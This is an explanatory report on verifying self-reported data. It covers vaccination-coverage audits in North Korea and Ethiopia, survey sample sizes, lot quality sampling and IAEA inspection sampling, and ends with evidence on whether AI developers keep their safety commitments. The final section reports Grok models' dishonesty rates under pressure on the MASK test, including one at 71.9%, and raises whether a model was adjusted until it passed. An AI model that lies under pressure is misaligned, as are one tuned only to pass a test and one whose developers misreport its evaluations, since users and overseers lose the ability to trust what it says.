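The county figures were just as odd. Tanchon's monthly totals for 2003 ran from 331 to 336 doses, and in six of those months the total was exactly 334. When the auditors added up the clinics' figures by computer, the totals ran from 320 to 379. Yomju had reported exactly 124 doses for six different months, and its monthly figures for 2002 were identical to those for 2003. County staff could not explain this. The auditors concluded that the county wanted to meet the audit's criteria and had reused its 2003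 figures to avoid admitting that the 2002 data were missing. If they were right, the audit prompted some of the false data.

None of this changed the score much, because the verification factor is calculated from totals for the whole year. Tanchon's suspicious monthly totals add up to 4,001 doses and the recalculated ones to 4,087, a difference of 2%.

The auditors heard two explanations, that the population was homogeneous and that the system was highly centralised, but neither accounts for the addition errors. Another possibility is that provinces reported the vaccine they had received instead of the doses they gave, and the centre may have shared out that vaccine in proportion to the number of infants. It seems less likely that someone at the national level invented the figures to impress a donor, since 68% was a poor result and they could have picked a better one.

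The neat clinic books are also weaker evidence than they appear. Some doctors listed every child due for vaccination before the monthly session and afterwards noted who had not come. If a doctor forgot to note an absence, the book would have shown a dose that nobody gave, and a recount would have included that dose. Clinics also kept the children's vaccination cards, so a household survey would not have found a separate copy at home.

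The national count of third doses rose by about 19,000 between 2002 and 2003, but the count fell in three of the four sampled counties. The national office had the same number of infants on file for both years, and its number was lower than the county's own for two of the counties.

The government had also excluded 38 of the 206 counties from the audit for security reasons, and the report warns that the results therefore cannot represent the whole country. In Tanchon, the auditors also had to leave out mountain clinics because they were told nobody could reach them in winter. Bosch-Capblanch and colleagues dropped audits from some of their analyses if more than 20% of districts were unreachable, but they kept North Korea's because its figure was 18%.

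The auditors recommended a further study of data accuracy in more districts. They learned more from the pattern of the numbers than from the calculation that decided whether a country passed. A reader who saw only North Korea's result of 0.93 would have ranked the country among the most reliable reporters in the programme.

### Ethiopia's conflicting surveys

Ethiopia's household surveys conflict with each other as well as with the government's figures. Pond and colleagues compared two types. The Demographic and Health Survey, part of an international programme, covers many health topics in one long interview, while the other type covers only vaccination. Three times in a row, Ethiopia followed a health survey with a vaccination survey about a year later, and each time the vaccination survey found much higher vaccination coverage.

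| Year measured | Type of survey | DTP3 coverage in survey | Administrative figure | Children with a written record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Health | 21% | 40% | 27% |
| 2000 | Vaccination | 56% | 42% | 52% |
| 2004 | Health | 32% | 66% | 37% |
| 2005 | Vaccination | 66% | 69% | 60% |
| 2010 | Health | 36% | 86% | 29% |
| 2011 | Vaccination | 60% | 87% | 63% |
| 2015 | Health | 53% | 96% | 57% |

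For the surveys for 2010 and 2011 both to be right, vaccination coverage in Ethiopia would have had to rise by 24 points in a year, while the administrative figure rose by one. Chance is not a plausible explanation, since the standard errors were only about two points. The survey behind the 2011 figure listed households and drew them at random, so the figure can't be blamed on the old practice of walking from house to house, which Ethiopia had used for its two earlier vaccination surveys.

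The last column of the table suggests part of the answer, which is that the vaccination surveys relied less often on caretakers' memories. From 2005 onwards, interviewers also searched the registers of nearby clinics for children whose records were missing, which made it possible to test how accurate those memories were.

For 595 of the 3,762 children in the survey for 2011, the researchers had both a clinic record and the caretaker's answer. According to the clinic records, 77.6% of these children had received the third dose, compared with 47.4% according to their caretakers. If the clinic registers were correct, the caretakers' answers understated coverage in this group by about 30 percentage points.

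The survey for 2011 relied on recall alone for 37% of children, and the health survey for 2010 relied on it for 71%. If recall understated coverage by 30 points for all of these children, true coverage was roughly 71% instead of 60% in the first survey and 57% instead of 36% in the second. The gap between the surveys would shrink from 24 points to 14. This correction is probably too large, because the 595 children were those whom researchers could find in a clinic register, and a child who is in no register is more likely to be unvaccinated. Recall error may therefore explain a good part of the conflict between the surveys, but even the full correction leaves both far below the government's administrative figures of 86% and 87%.

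Blood tests also suggest that recall can understate vaccination coverage. Pond and colleagues cite a study of three Ethiopian districts in which coverage by recall was 10 percentage points lower than in clinic registers for the same children. It was 27 points lower than the share of children with protective antibodies against tetanus, although a child may have these after fewer than three doses.

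### Recall can err in either direction

Caretakers' recall can err in either direction, so statisticians can't just add a standard correction for forgotten doses. Studies in other poor and middle-income countries have found that recall overstated coverage by as much as 43 percentage points in some places and understated it by up to 10 in others. Roll-Hansen and colleagues had concluded from the literature that caretakers' answers are mostly reliable and that forgotten doses were unlikely to make surveys understate coverage. That may be true on average, but it didn't describe Ethiopia well.

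Surveys in Nigeria show how much caretakers' recall can distort a trend in vaccination coverage. *Reply to comments on Monitoring vaccination coverage* (Cutts, Claquin and colleagues, 2016) separates doses that interviewers saw on a card from doses that caretakers remembered. Surveys in 2010, 2011 and 2013 put DTP3 coverage at 68%, 45% and 38%. Almost all of the fall was in remembered doses, which dropped from 43% to 18% and then 16%, while the share of children with the third dose on a card changed little, at 25%, 26% and 22%. The 2010 survey probably asked the questions differently or its interviewers accepted vaguer answers, since parents' memories are unlikely to have changed so much in three years.

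Some survey errors are unrelated to memory. Two later Nigerian surveys, less than two years apart, put coverage at 34% and then 57%, again with standard errors below two points. Pond and colleagues cite an analysis that attributes much of the inconsistency between Nigerian surveys to the weights used to combine results from different states. Cutts and colleagues mention a country where surveys showed no apparent fall in coverage even though it had run out of DTP vaccine for seven months.

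A survey's published margin of error covers only the chance variation in who was sampled. It leaves out errors from parents' faulty memories, careless interviewing and incorrect weights, which mattered far more in these cases. An estimate can therefore be wrong by 20 points even if it is fully independent of the government.

### Why officials distrusted the surveys

In 2017 Pond's team interviewed 106 Ethiopian officials responsible for vaccination in the regions and zones. Most were sceptical of the Demographic and Health Surveys. They objected that the samples were too small and unrepresentative, and that parents forget. They also said that interviewers had too little training and supervision and, in some regions, did not speak the local language. Surveys could also be several years apart, whereas clinic reports arrived all the time from every district.

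Their complaint about sample size is weak, because a survey of about 2,000 children is easily large enough to tell 36% from 86%. Their complaint about memory is much stronger, as the 595 children show. In every region, some officials also described false over-reporting in their own data and attributed it to the desire for recognition and promotion.

The officials had more confidence in the vaccination surveys, partly because Ethiopians ran them and partly because the results were closer to the administrative figures. One official admitted not knowing how those surveys collected their data, but thought the result "seems like an average one". This is poor reasoning, since a figure halfway between two wrong ones can also be wrong. An official with a target to meet also has an obvious reason to prefer the survey that gives the higher result. The health ministry went further, citing only administrative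 figures in the vaccination sections of its annual performance reports for six years running.

### How WHO and UNICEF choose between sources

WHO and UNICEF depart from a government's figure only when other evidence challenges it. *A Formal Representation of the WHO and UNICEF Estimates* (Burton, Kowalski and colleagues, 2012) sets out their rules precisely enough for a computer to apply them.

The program first removes implausible government reports, along with surveys of fewer than 300 children. For years with both a report and a survey, it uses the government's figure if the two are less than ten percentage points apart, and the survey's figure if they are further apart. Danovaro-Holliday and colleagues stress that it never averages the sources. Egypt reported 97% for 2004 and a survey found 93.5%, so the estimate was 97%. If the survey had found 85%, the estimate would have been 85%.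 For years without a survey, the program follows the year-to-year changes in the government's reports, shifting the figures where necessary to fit the nearest surveys.

The ten-point rule is simple and transparent, but a small change in the survey result can greatly change the estimate. If a government reports 90% coverage and a survey finds 81%, the estimate is 90%, but if the survey finds 79%, the estimate is 79%. The two-point difference in the survey could easily be due to chance, yet it moves the estimate by 11 points. The rule also lets a government overstate coverage by up to nine points every year without correction.

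WHO and UNICEF also adjust for faulty memory. They assume that caretakers without a card remember whether a child started a course of vaccine better than whether the child finished it. Suppose that, among children with cards, 80% had the first dose and 72% had the third, so nine in ten of those who started also finished. If caretakers without cards report a first dose for 60% of their children, the adjusted figure for the third dose is nine-tenths of that, or 54%, whatever they said about the third dose. This helps when caretakers lose count of doses, but not when they forget the whole course.

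A working group can overrule the program if it records its reasons. For Rwanda in 1994, the year of the genocide, the group accepted a report that coverage had collapsed and put it at 23%. The statistical model behind the 2008 *Lancet* study, which included no information about the genocide, gave 89.4%. Across the 3,864 estimates common to both methods, 77% of the WHO and UNICEF figures fell within the model's margin of error.

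The method did not do well in Ethiopia, which was a harder test. After the first pair of surveys, WHO and UNICEF assumed that clinics were reporting too few vaccinations. The vaccination survey for 2005 then nearly matched the administrative figure, so they decided that the government's reports were reliable. No new survey took place for almost six years, and their estimate rose with those reports. Gavi paid Ethiopia $13.96 million in rewards during that time, before the survey that found 36%.

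In 2014, local WHO and UNICEF staff agreed with the government on a compromise coverage estimate for the previous year, ten percentage points below the administrative figure. They kept the same deduction for 2015, which implied coverage of 86%, but the next survey found 53%.

Since 2012 WHO and UNICEF have at least flagged such problems by grading their confidence in each estimate from one star to three. Every estimate for Ethiopia has had one star, which means it differs by more than ten points from the administrative figure, a survey or both. The grade shows users that the evidence conflicts, but it does not give a range that probably contains the true figure.

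### Combining sources with different weaknesses

In *Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling Approaches for Combining Information From Multiple Data Sources*, Utazi, Jochem and colleagues (2026), whose team includes WHO and UNICEF staff, propose a replacement that would give such a range. Their model treats true coverage as an unknown quantity and every source as an imperfect measure of it. In the version that performed better in most of their simulations, each type of source has its own pattern of error. The model gives surveys more weight, in line with expert opinion, but treats no source as the gold standard. The range widens where evidence is thin or missing.

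But a better model can't make up for missing evidence. Of the 27,462 vaccine coverage figures that Utazi and colleagues collected for 2000 to 2019, only 7% came from surveys. The rest came from governments. About half of these were administrative figures, and half were "official" figures, which are a government's best estimate after any corrections. The two are often the same number, so their agreement doesn't confirm either one. Sixty-three of the 194 countries had no survey for any of the five vaccine doses in the study.

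More surveys would help only if they were done well. Cutts and colleagues doubt that frequent surveys are always the best investment, particularly where governments do not act on the results. They point to the Americas, where vaccination programmes made strong progress while the regional health organisation rarely recommended or paid for surveys. The organisation focused instead on routine records, disease surveillance and laboratories.

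Checks are most useful together when they go wrong for different reasons. A lost tally sheet lowers a verification factor but doesn't affect a mother's survey answers, which depend on her memory. Pond and colleagues recommend adding vaccine deliveries to the comparison. A country can't give more doses than it has received, so supply records set a ceiling on the doses it can truthfully report. The ceiling may be well above the true number, because clinics throw away some of what they receive. In the North Korean clinics, wastage ranged from 7% to 72%.

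Researchers who combine several sources into one estimate still have to persuade officials to accept it. *Estimation of infant vaccination coverage at national and region level in Ethiopia* describes an attempt to build a national estimate this way, region by region. The result differed from the administrative figure, and the researchers report that officials accepted the new estimate more readily because Ethiopians had led the work.

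## How many cases must an auditor sample?

To estimate what share of cases comply with a rule, an auditor needs a random sample of about 385. Classifying districts as good or bad can take as few as 19 cases per district, but finding a violation that affects one case in a thousand takes about 3,000. These sample sizes account only for chance variation in which cases are drawn, not for errors like those in Ethiopia's surveys.

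### Estimating a rate

The number of cases needed to estimate a rate is:

n = z² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the rate the auditor expects to find, d is the acceptable margin of error, and z depends on the confidence level (1.96 for 95%). An auditor who has no estimate of p usually assumes 50%. Nutrition International's *Module 5. Sample size* explains that this assumption is safe because it gives the largest sample. For a margin of 5 percentage points, the formula gives 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² = 384.2, which rounds up to 385. If many auditors each drew a sample of this size, about 95% would get a result within five points of the true rate.

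Halving the margin of error quadruples the sample, because the formula squares the margin. A margin of 10 points requires 97 cases, and a margin of 2.5 points requires 1,537. The size of the population hardly matters unless it is small. The same sample size of 385 is enough for a district of 50,000 children or a country of 50 million, while a list of 1,000 cases still requires 278.

The required sample grows quickly when officials want a separate figure for each area. Cutts, Claquin and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring vaccination coverage*, give the example of a country with 10 provinces and 150 districts. Matching the precision planned for the whole country in every province takes 10 times the sample, and matching it in every district takes 150 times. Interviewers also have to visit many more homes than the number of children they need. In one of the paper's examples, a survey of 645 children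 aged 12 to 23 months requires visits to 3,225 households.

### Cases that come in groups

The formula assumes that the auditor draws each case independently from the whole population. In a vaccination survey that could mean travelling to hundreds of villages to see one child in each. Survey teams usually draw villages first and then several children in each village, which statisticians call a two-stage cluster sample. It saves travel, but children in the same village tend to use the same clinic, so a seventh child adds less information than the first. The design effect is the factor by which the sample has to grow to make up for this:

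design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

In this formula, m is the number of cases in each cluster and ρ measures how similar those cases are. If children in the same village are no more alike than children from different villages, ρ is 0 and the design effect is 1. If every village has vaccinated either all its children or none, ρ is 1, and sampling seven children from one village gives no more information than sampling one.

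WHO's traditional survey sampled seven children from each of 30 villages, for a target margin of 10 points. With ρ at 1/6, the design effect is 1 + 6 × 1/6 = 2, so the 97 cases from the simple formula become 194, and the survey's 210 children are enough. For a margin of five points, the 385 cases become 770. Researchers in Kenya planned a measles survey this way (*Measles containing vaccine coverage and factors associated with its uptake among children*). They expected 22% of children to have had the second dose, which gave a sample of 264, and doubled it to 528.

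A value of 1/6 now looks too low. According to Rhoda, Soofi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size parameters for vaccination coverage cluster surveys*, WHO assumed in its materials until 2015 that ρ would rarely be higher. Guidance finalised in 2018 suggests 1/3 for routine vaccination when planners have no recent evidence. With seven children per village, that raises the design effect to 3 and the sample from 770 to 1,155. But 1/3 can be too high. Rhoda and colleagues examined 18 outcomes in two national surveys of Pakistan, and they advise using smaller values when the expected result is close to 0% or 100%.

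Some surveys turn out far less precise than planned. *Lessons from Recent Measles Post-Campaign Coverage Surveys Worldwide* reports design effects between 10.8 and 28.5 in the six states of one survey. Children within each cluster were very similar, and the survey sampled an unusually large number from each. At a design effect of 28.5, a sample of 1,000 children is about as informative as 35 children drawn independently.

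Visiting more villages usually helps more than interviewing more children in each. The table applies the formula to four designs discussed in *Old and new cluster designs in emergency field surveys*, assuming ρ is 1/3 and true coverage is 50%.

| Villages × children in each | Total children | Design effect | Equivalent independent sample | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 × 30 | 900 | 10.7 | 84 | ±10.7 points |
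| 30 × 7 | 210 | 3.0 | 70 | ±11.7 points |
| 33 × 6 | 198 | 2.7 | 74 | ±11.4 points |
| 67 × 3 | 201 | 1.7 | 121 | ±8.9 points |

The first design, with 900 children, gives a less precise result than the last, with 201. The difference would be much smaller for a condition that varies little between villages. *Old and new cluster designs* gives typical design effects of 1.2 to 2.0 for acute malnutrition and anaemia, 5 or more for vaccination coverage, and 10 or more for access to clean water or latrines. Clustering is one reason for the wide margins of error in Gavi's audits.

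Planners have to guess ρ before the survey and learn its value only afterwards. *Routine Immunization Coverage and Immunization Card Retention in Pakistan*, a report on a national survey, therefore says that it is impossible to predict the precision of a cluster survey accurately. A cautious auditor would plan for a high ρ and publish the margin of error achieved.

### Passing or failing a district

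A health official may only need to know whether a district needs help, not whether its coverage is 74% or 79%. Officials can find this out from far fewer cases by using lot quality assurance sampling (LQAS). The method comes from factories, where inspectors test a few items from each batch, or lot, and accept or reject the whole lot.

The designer of an LQAS survey chooses a level of coverage that is clearly good and one that is clearly bad, say 80% and 50%, and then looks for a small sample and a pass mark that rarely misjudge either. One common answer is to sample 19 children and pass the district if at least 13 of them have had the vaccine. The chance of passing comes from the binomial distribution:

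chance of passing = sum, for k = 13 to 19, of C(19, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁹⁻ᵏ

C(19, k) is the number of ways of choosing k children out of 19, and p is true coverage. If true coverage is 80%, the district passes 93% of the time, so the rule wrongly fails a good district about 7% of the time. If true coverage is 50%, it wrongly passes the district about 8% of the time. Between those two levels the result is much less reliable:

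| True coverage | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8% |
| 60% | 31% |
| 65% | 48% |
| 70% | 67% |
| 75% | 83% |
| 80% | 93% |

A district with 65% coverage has about an even chance of passing. Cutts and colleagues call this range the grey area, and they warn that a district may be in it whether it passes or fails. A larger sample narrows the grey area, but telling 80% coverage from 70%, with each error rate at about 10%, takes roughly 120 children instead of 19. With a sample that large, the auditor could instead estimate coverage to within about nine percentage points.

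Users also tend to confuse the 8% chance that a bad district passes with the chance that a district which passed is bad. If 80 districts out of 100 have 80% coverage and the other 20 have 50%, about 75 good districts and two bad ones will pass, so about 2% of the passes are wrong. If only 20 districts are good and 80 are bad, about 19 good ones and seven bad ones will pass, and more than a quarter of the passes are wrong. *Bayes-LQAS* traces an error in a published paper to this kind of confusion. It proposes building prior information about districts into the method, so that officials get the probabilities they want. The results then depend on how good that information is, which is awkward if it comes from the same officials whose figures are in doubt.

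Clustering is another weakness, because the error rates above assume that the auditor draws all 19 children independently. In an extreme case, half the villages in a district have vaccinated every child and the other half none, so true coverage is 50%. An interviewer who finds all 19 children in one village will pass the district half the time, instead of 8% of the time. *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling* (Hedt-Gauthier, Mitsunaga and colleagues, 2013) gives a method for calculating larger samples and new pass marks that allow for the similarity within clusters. The method was designed for checking community health workers' data in Rwanda.

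Defenders of LQAS can fairly reply that it was never meant to estimate coverage in a single district. *Choosing a Cluster Sampling Design for Lot Quality Assurance Sampling Surveys* points out that local staff can analyse the results themselves, so they can act sooner. Analysts can also combine the small samples. Twenty districts with 19 children each give 380 children, enough to estimate coverage across all 20 to within about five points if each district is weighted by its population. The method works well for finding the worst districts quickly, but it is a poor basis for paying or punishing a district near the pass mark, because whether that district passes depends largely on luck.

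### Finding at least one violation

An LQAS district can pass with six unvaccinated children in the sample. For some rules even one breach matters, and then the auditor needs a sample large enough to be likely to include one. If a share π of all cases are violations, each random draw has a chance of 1 − π of being clean, and n draws have a chance of (1 − π)ⁿ of all being clean. Setting that equal to β, the accepted chance of missing every violation, gives:

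n = ln(β) ÷ ln(1 − π)

With β at 5%, the auditor needs 59 cases if the violation rate is 5%, 299 if it is 1% and 2,995 if it is 0.1%, or roughly 3 divided by the rate. Jose (2023) gives the same formula for product testing, where engineers call it the success run theorem.

These samples are large enough to find a violation but often too small to estimate how common violations are. If an auditor checks 59 cases and finds one violation, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.04% to 9%, so the auditor still cannot say whether violations are rare.

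A clean sample also cannot rule out rare violations. Finding no violations in 299 random cases is strong evidence that the true rate is below 1%, because a rate of 1% or more would produce a clean sample at most one time in 20. But a rate of 0.1%, which means 1,000 violations in a population of a million cases, would produce a clean sample of that size about 74% of the time. The North American Plant Protection Organization gives the same warning to officials who inspect shipments for pests: "Sampling can never prove that a pest is truly absent."

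The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every violation in the sample. If the auditor recognises only 80% of them, a violation rate of 5% looks like 4%, and the sample has to grow from 59 cases to 74. If a violator has hidden the evidence so well that the auditor can't recognise any violations, a larger sample won't help.

### Short lists and nuclear inspections

When the list of cases is short, the chance of finding a violation improves with each draw, because the auditor never checks the same case twice. Financial auditors face this problem with a company's invoices, and nuclear inspectors face it with a store of containers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that countries have not diverted nuclear material to weapons. Its statistical manual, IAEA (1982), uses this formula for a list of N items of which r are false:

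n = N × (1 − β^(1/r))

Each false item has a chance of 1 − n/N of staying out of the sample, so the chance that all r of them stay out is roughly (1 − n/N)ʳ. Setting that equal to β and solving for n gives the formula, which slightly overestimates the sample size needed. For a list of 100 items with five false items, it gives 46, while the exact calculation gives 45. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, by Krieger and Burr of the agency, found that the exact method never reduces the sample by more than three items in any case relevant to nuclear inspections.

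The sample may have to include almost everything on a short list. Suppose 1% of the items are violations and the auditor accepts a 5% chance of missing them all. The auditor must then check 296 items on a list of 10,000, 259 on a list of 1,000, and 95 on a list of 100, which contains only one violation. If there is one violation among 20 items, the auditor must check 19, and checking the last one adds little work.

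Inspectors who always check a fixed percentage therefore get very uneven protection. NAPPO teaches plant inspectors that this practice is inconsistent and not technically defensible. If 5% of the items are bad, a 10% sample from a list of 100 has only a 42% chance of including a bad one. A 10% sample from a list of 5,000 is virtually certain to include one, but the inspector checks hundreds more items than necessary.

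The agency calculates r from the amount of material whose loss it wants to detect. In one of its examples, a plant has 12,000 containers with 20 kg of uranium each, and inspectors want to detect the loss of 1,500 kg. Someone who wanted to falsify as few records as possible would empty 75 containers completely, so r is 75 and the sample is 470 containers. In another example, a store has 360 containers with 0.375 kg of plutonium each. Inspectors want to detect the loss of 8 kg, or about 21 containers, and the sample is 48.

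A thief might instead take a little from many containers so that a quick test would miss the loss. If the quick test misses losses of up to 20%, the thief could take 4 kg from each of 375 containers. The inspectors respond by measuring a smaller random sample with a more accurate instrument. A sample of 96 containers is enough because more of the containers now have false records. An auditor can combine the same two methods for other kinds of records, using a quick check on many cases to find large falsehoods and a thorough check on a few to find small, widespread ones.

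The thief could also spread the theft across several groups of containers, each with its own sample. A thief who takes half the amount from each of two groups has a 22% chance of escaping detection in each, but the chance of escaping in both is 0.22 × 0.22, or about 5%, the same as before. In the manual's three examples of splitting 1,500 kg among seven groups, the chance of escape is between 4.3% and 4.9%.

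The manual also treats the problem as a game, in which the thief chooses what to falsify to maximize the chance of escape and the inspector chooses samples to keep that best chance as low as possible. The resulting sample sizes are almost the same as those from the simpler formula, which is reassuring because that formula was not designed for such a clever opponent.

The formula assumes that all the items in a group contain the same amount. Jaech and Donoho (1989) note in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* that this is rarely exactly true, and suggest how to adjust the sample. If a few containers hold much more than the rest, a thief can reach the same total by falsifying fewer of them.

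All this depends on a complete list of items. Nuclear plants have to provide one, but *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) rates the feasibility of an equivalent inventory of AI data centre hardware as low, because no central body exists to demand it.

### Random and risk-based selection

A simple random sample can miss small groups that matter. If 50 of 1,000 cases are unusually risky, a random sample of 59 would include about three of them. In a stratified sample, the auditor divides the cases into groups, or strata, and draws at random from each, so every group is represented. If the auditor draws a larger share of the sample from groups where they expect more problems, the sample is also risk-based.

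The auditor then has to weight the results. Suppose an auditor checks all 50 risky cases and finds 10 violations, then checks 100 of the other 950 and finds one. The raw rate is 11 out of 150, or 7.3%. But the one violation among the 100 ordinary cases stands for about 9.5 among the 950, so the best estimate for the whole list is 19.5 violations in 1,000, or about 2%.

*How Do We Know Our Program Works at Scale* (2026) describes a large stratified survey by New Incentives, a charity that promotes infant vaccination in northern Nigeria. The charity divides populated areas into squares half a kilometre wide and draws squares at random within each local area, in proportion to population. In 2025 its staff surveyed more than 26,000 households this way. The survey excludes places that are too dangerous and places within 5 km of clinics where the programme may already have had an effect, so the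 results do not cover people who live there.

Risk-based selection finds more violations per case checked than random selection if the auditor judges the risks correctly. If the auditor checks only the cases that look risky, nobody will discover mistakes in that judgement, and a violator who works out the criteria can break the rules in cases that look safe. The auditor must therefore also check a random sample of the cases that look safe. This gives every case some chance of being checked, and only this sample can show how common violations are among the cases that look safe. If it turns up as many violations per case as the risky part of the sample, the auditor needs better criteria.

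Auditors can also use earlier results to reduce the sample. ISO (2022), an international standard for financial auditing, sets out a two-stage plan in which the auditor uses prior information to decide how much to trust the records at the start. The auditor checks a first sample and draws a second if necessary. The first may be enough if the records are very good or very bad. Starting with more trust makes sense when it is based on previous random checks, but not when it is based on the audited party's own reports, because those are the claims the audit is supposed to test.

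### Why surprise matters

Random selection loses much of its value if the audited party learns early which cases the auditor will check, because it can correct those cases and leave the rest alone. Advance notice of inspection dates creates the same problem. Suppose a company switches off a required safeguard on one day in ten. If it knows when inspectors are coming, it can make sure the safeguard is on. If they come unannounced on one random day each month, the chance that at least one of the year's 12 visits falls on a day when the safeguard is off is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%.

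Nuclear inspectors normally have to give notice, according to the IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms. The standard agreement requires at least 24 hours' notice for plants with plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5%, and a week for others. But it also lets inspectors make some routine inspections without notice, "in accordance with the principle of random sampling".

At plants that make nuclear fuel, the operator sends its operating data to an electronic mailbox in near real time, and inspectors arrive at short notice on random dates. The operator therefore has to commit to a figure before it knows whether anyone will check. Inspectors also sometimes visit several plants at once, so that one plant can't lend material to another for inspectors to count twice.

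New Incentives checks its interviewers by randomly selecting many survey days for a back-check, in which a second interviewer visits the same homes and repeats some of the questions. Supervisors also make unannounced back-checks, partly to catch interviewers who collude.

On a surprise visit, the right person may be out. The auditor should not replace a case that could not be checked with an easier one, because the missing cases may well be worse than average. Cutts and colleagues warn of this in household surveys, where a family that is out in the fields when the interviewer calls may also have been out when the vaccinators came. An auditor should therefore decide before the first visit how many times to return, and report every case that remains unchecked.

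## What is known about whether AI developers keep their commitments?

Nobody has drawn a random sample of AI developers' safety commitments and checked how many the companies kept. The evidence consists of two scorecards and a handful of disputes. Researchers compiled the scorecards mostly from documents the companies chose to publish, and in the disputes critics compared a company's promise with its conduct. In one dispute, xAI released a model that, by its own figures, exceeded a limit it had set six days earlier. The other disputes are harder to judge because they depend on ambiguous wording or on tests that only the company has seen.

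### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that accepted the White House commitments on 30 yes-or-no indicators, for a total of 480 decisions. They used only documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks, news reports and outside analysis. Two of the researchers scored every item separately, without checking whether the documents were true, and agreed on 363 of the 480 (75.6%). The whole team then discussed the rest. The team attributes much of the disagreement to vague commitments.

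The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple lowest, with four (13%), though Apple had joined only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The members may take more care over safety, or they may just write more about it.

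Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of the 16 received no points. Elsewhere the paper gives this average as 22.9%, because its score table gives Palantir all three security points while its text lists Palantir among the 11 companies with none. The discrepancy changes the overall average by less than a percentage point.

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so these scores do not show that 11 companies left their models unprotected. A company may have good reasons to keep its defences against theft secret, and apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish proof of what they did. A company with strong but secret security would get no credit for it, like the clinic that vaccinated 100 children and then lost its tally sheets.

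A zero for public reporting is stronger evidence of a broken promise, because the companies had promised to publish. Only five of the 16 companies received the point for reporting safety evaluations. But the commitments covered only new models more powerful than existing ones, so a company that had not released such a model may have had nothing to report.

Companies could also receive points without showing that they had complied. They averaged 92% on watermarking, which helps people recognise AI-generated sound and images, but half of them received those points by default because they made no models that produce sound or images. Leaving out those companies' watermarking items lowers the overall average from 53% to 50%. Meta received a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual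 exploitation.

Wang's team also rejected some of the companies' claims. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information with other companies and governments by publishing material about its models, but the team gave points only for sharing beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who report security flaws, but did not say whether they covered its AI systems. Because nobody had defined compliance, either company could honestly have believed it had complied.

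### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and covers evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts gave grades from A+ to F in the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades but keeps the individual ones confidential, so readers can't see how far the experts disagreed.

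Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. OpenAI's grade is a C in the index's table but a C+ in its text. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had also taken the top three places in Wang's ranking, but this is weak confirmation because both studies rely heavily on what companies publish about themselves.

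The institute also sent the companies a survey, which five of the nine answered. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify the companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It did not try to grade how well companies protect model weights, because they rarely disclose enough information. The grades also cover matters on which a company may have promised nothing, such as military work or support for a public statement against developing superintelligence, so a poor grade is not evidence of a broken commitment.

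However, one of the institute's findings concerns a specific promise. At the Seoul summit, Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) agreed to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025, but the institute found no published framework from either company. Unless its researchers overlooked a document, these are two clear cases of an unkept commitment. They are also unusually easy to check, because anyone can look for a published framework.

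### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI made the same promise in Seoul and kept it late. In a draft framework of February 2025, xAI (2025) said it would publish an updated version within three months, but it took six. In the meantime it released its Grok 4 model without a public safety report, as Fortune (2025) pointed out.

xAI (2025) set a numerical limit in the framework it published on 20 August, which is rare in such documents. It would deploy a system only if its dishonesty rate was below 50% on MASK, a set of 1,000 questions. For each question, testers put the model under pressure to lie, then ask it about the same fact in a neutral setting and compare the answers. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model's neutral answers are consistent but its answer under pressure contradicts them.

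| Model | Date of model card | Dishonesty rate | Limit in xAI's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | below 50% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | below 50% |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | November 2025 | 49% | below 50% |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27% (modified test) | below 50% |
| Grok 4.5 | Summer 2026 | 0.67% (regraded test) | none |

The 71.9% comes from xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days after the framework. In the card, xAI wrote that the result did not "pose serious concerns" because the model was for coding, was not expected to be widely used as a general assistant, and had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4. The card does not mention the limit, and the sentence that sets the limit makes no exception for coding models. xAI also wrote that it ran the test because people could use the model as a general-purpose chat model.

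Drew reported the breach for the news site The Information in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. How much the breach mattered for safety is less clear. AI Lab Watch, a watchdog, argues in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that MASK has almost nothing to do with the catastrophic risks the limit was supposed to address. xAI had not replied to the post. If AI Lab Watch is right, xAI broke a limit that was easy to check but did little to protect anyone. But Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the danger of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it acts on its own as a coding agent.

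The next result was just under the 50% limit. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives a dishonesty rate of 49% for the version that reasons before it answers and 46% for the version that doesn't. (Gallagher mistakenly calls the 49% an honesty rate.) If we treat the 1,000 questions as a random sample of possible questions, the margin of error is about three points, so the test can't show that the reasoning version's underlying rate is below 50%. But the limit applied to the measured rate, so xAI complied. The card does not disclose whether xAI adjusted the model until it passed.

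In the same card, xAI corrected an error in earlier cards, which had said that a test of harmful requests covered six languages when xAI had run only the English prompts. Nobody outside the company could have found this error from the published scores.

xAI kept the 50% limit in its framework of December 2025, in which xAI (2025) states that the document complies with California's new AI safety law. The test itself then changed. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports 27% on a "modified version" of MASK and does not explain the modification. In a new framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) replaced the numerical limit with an overall judgement about whether risks are acceptable.

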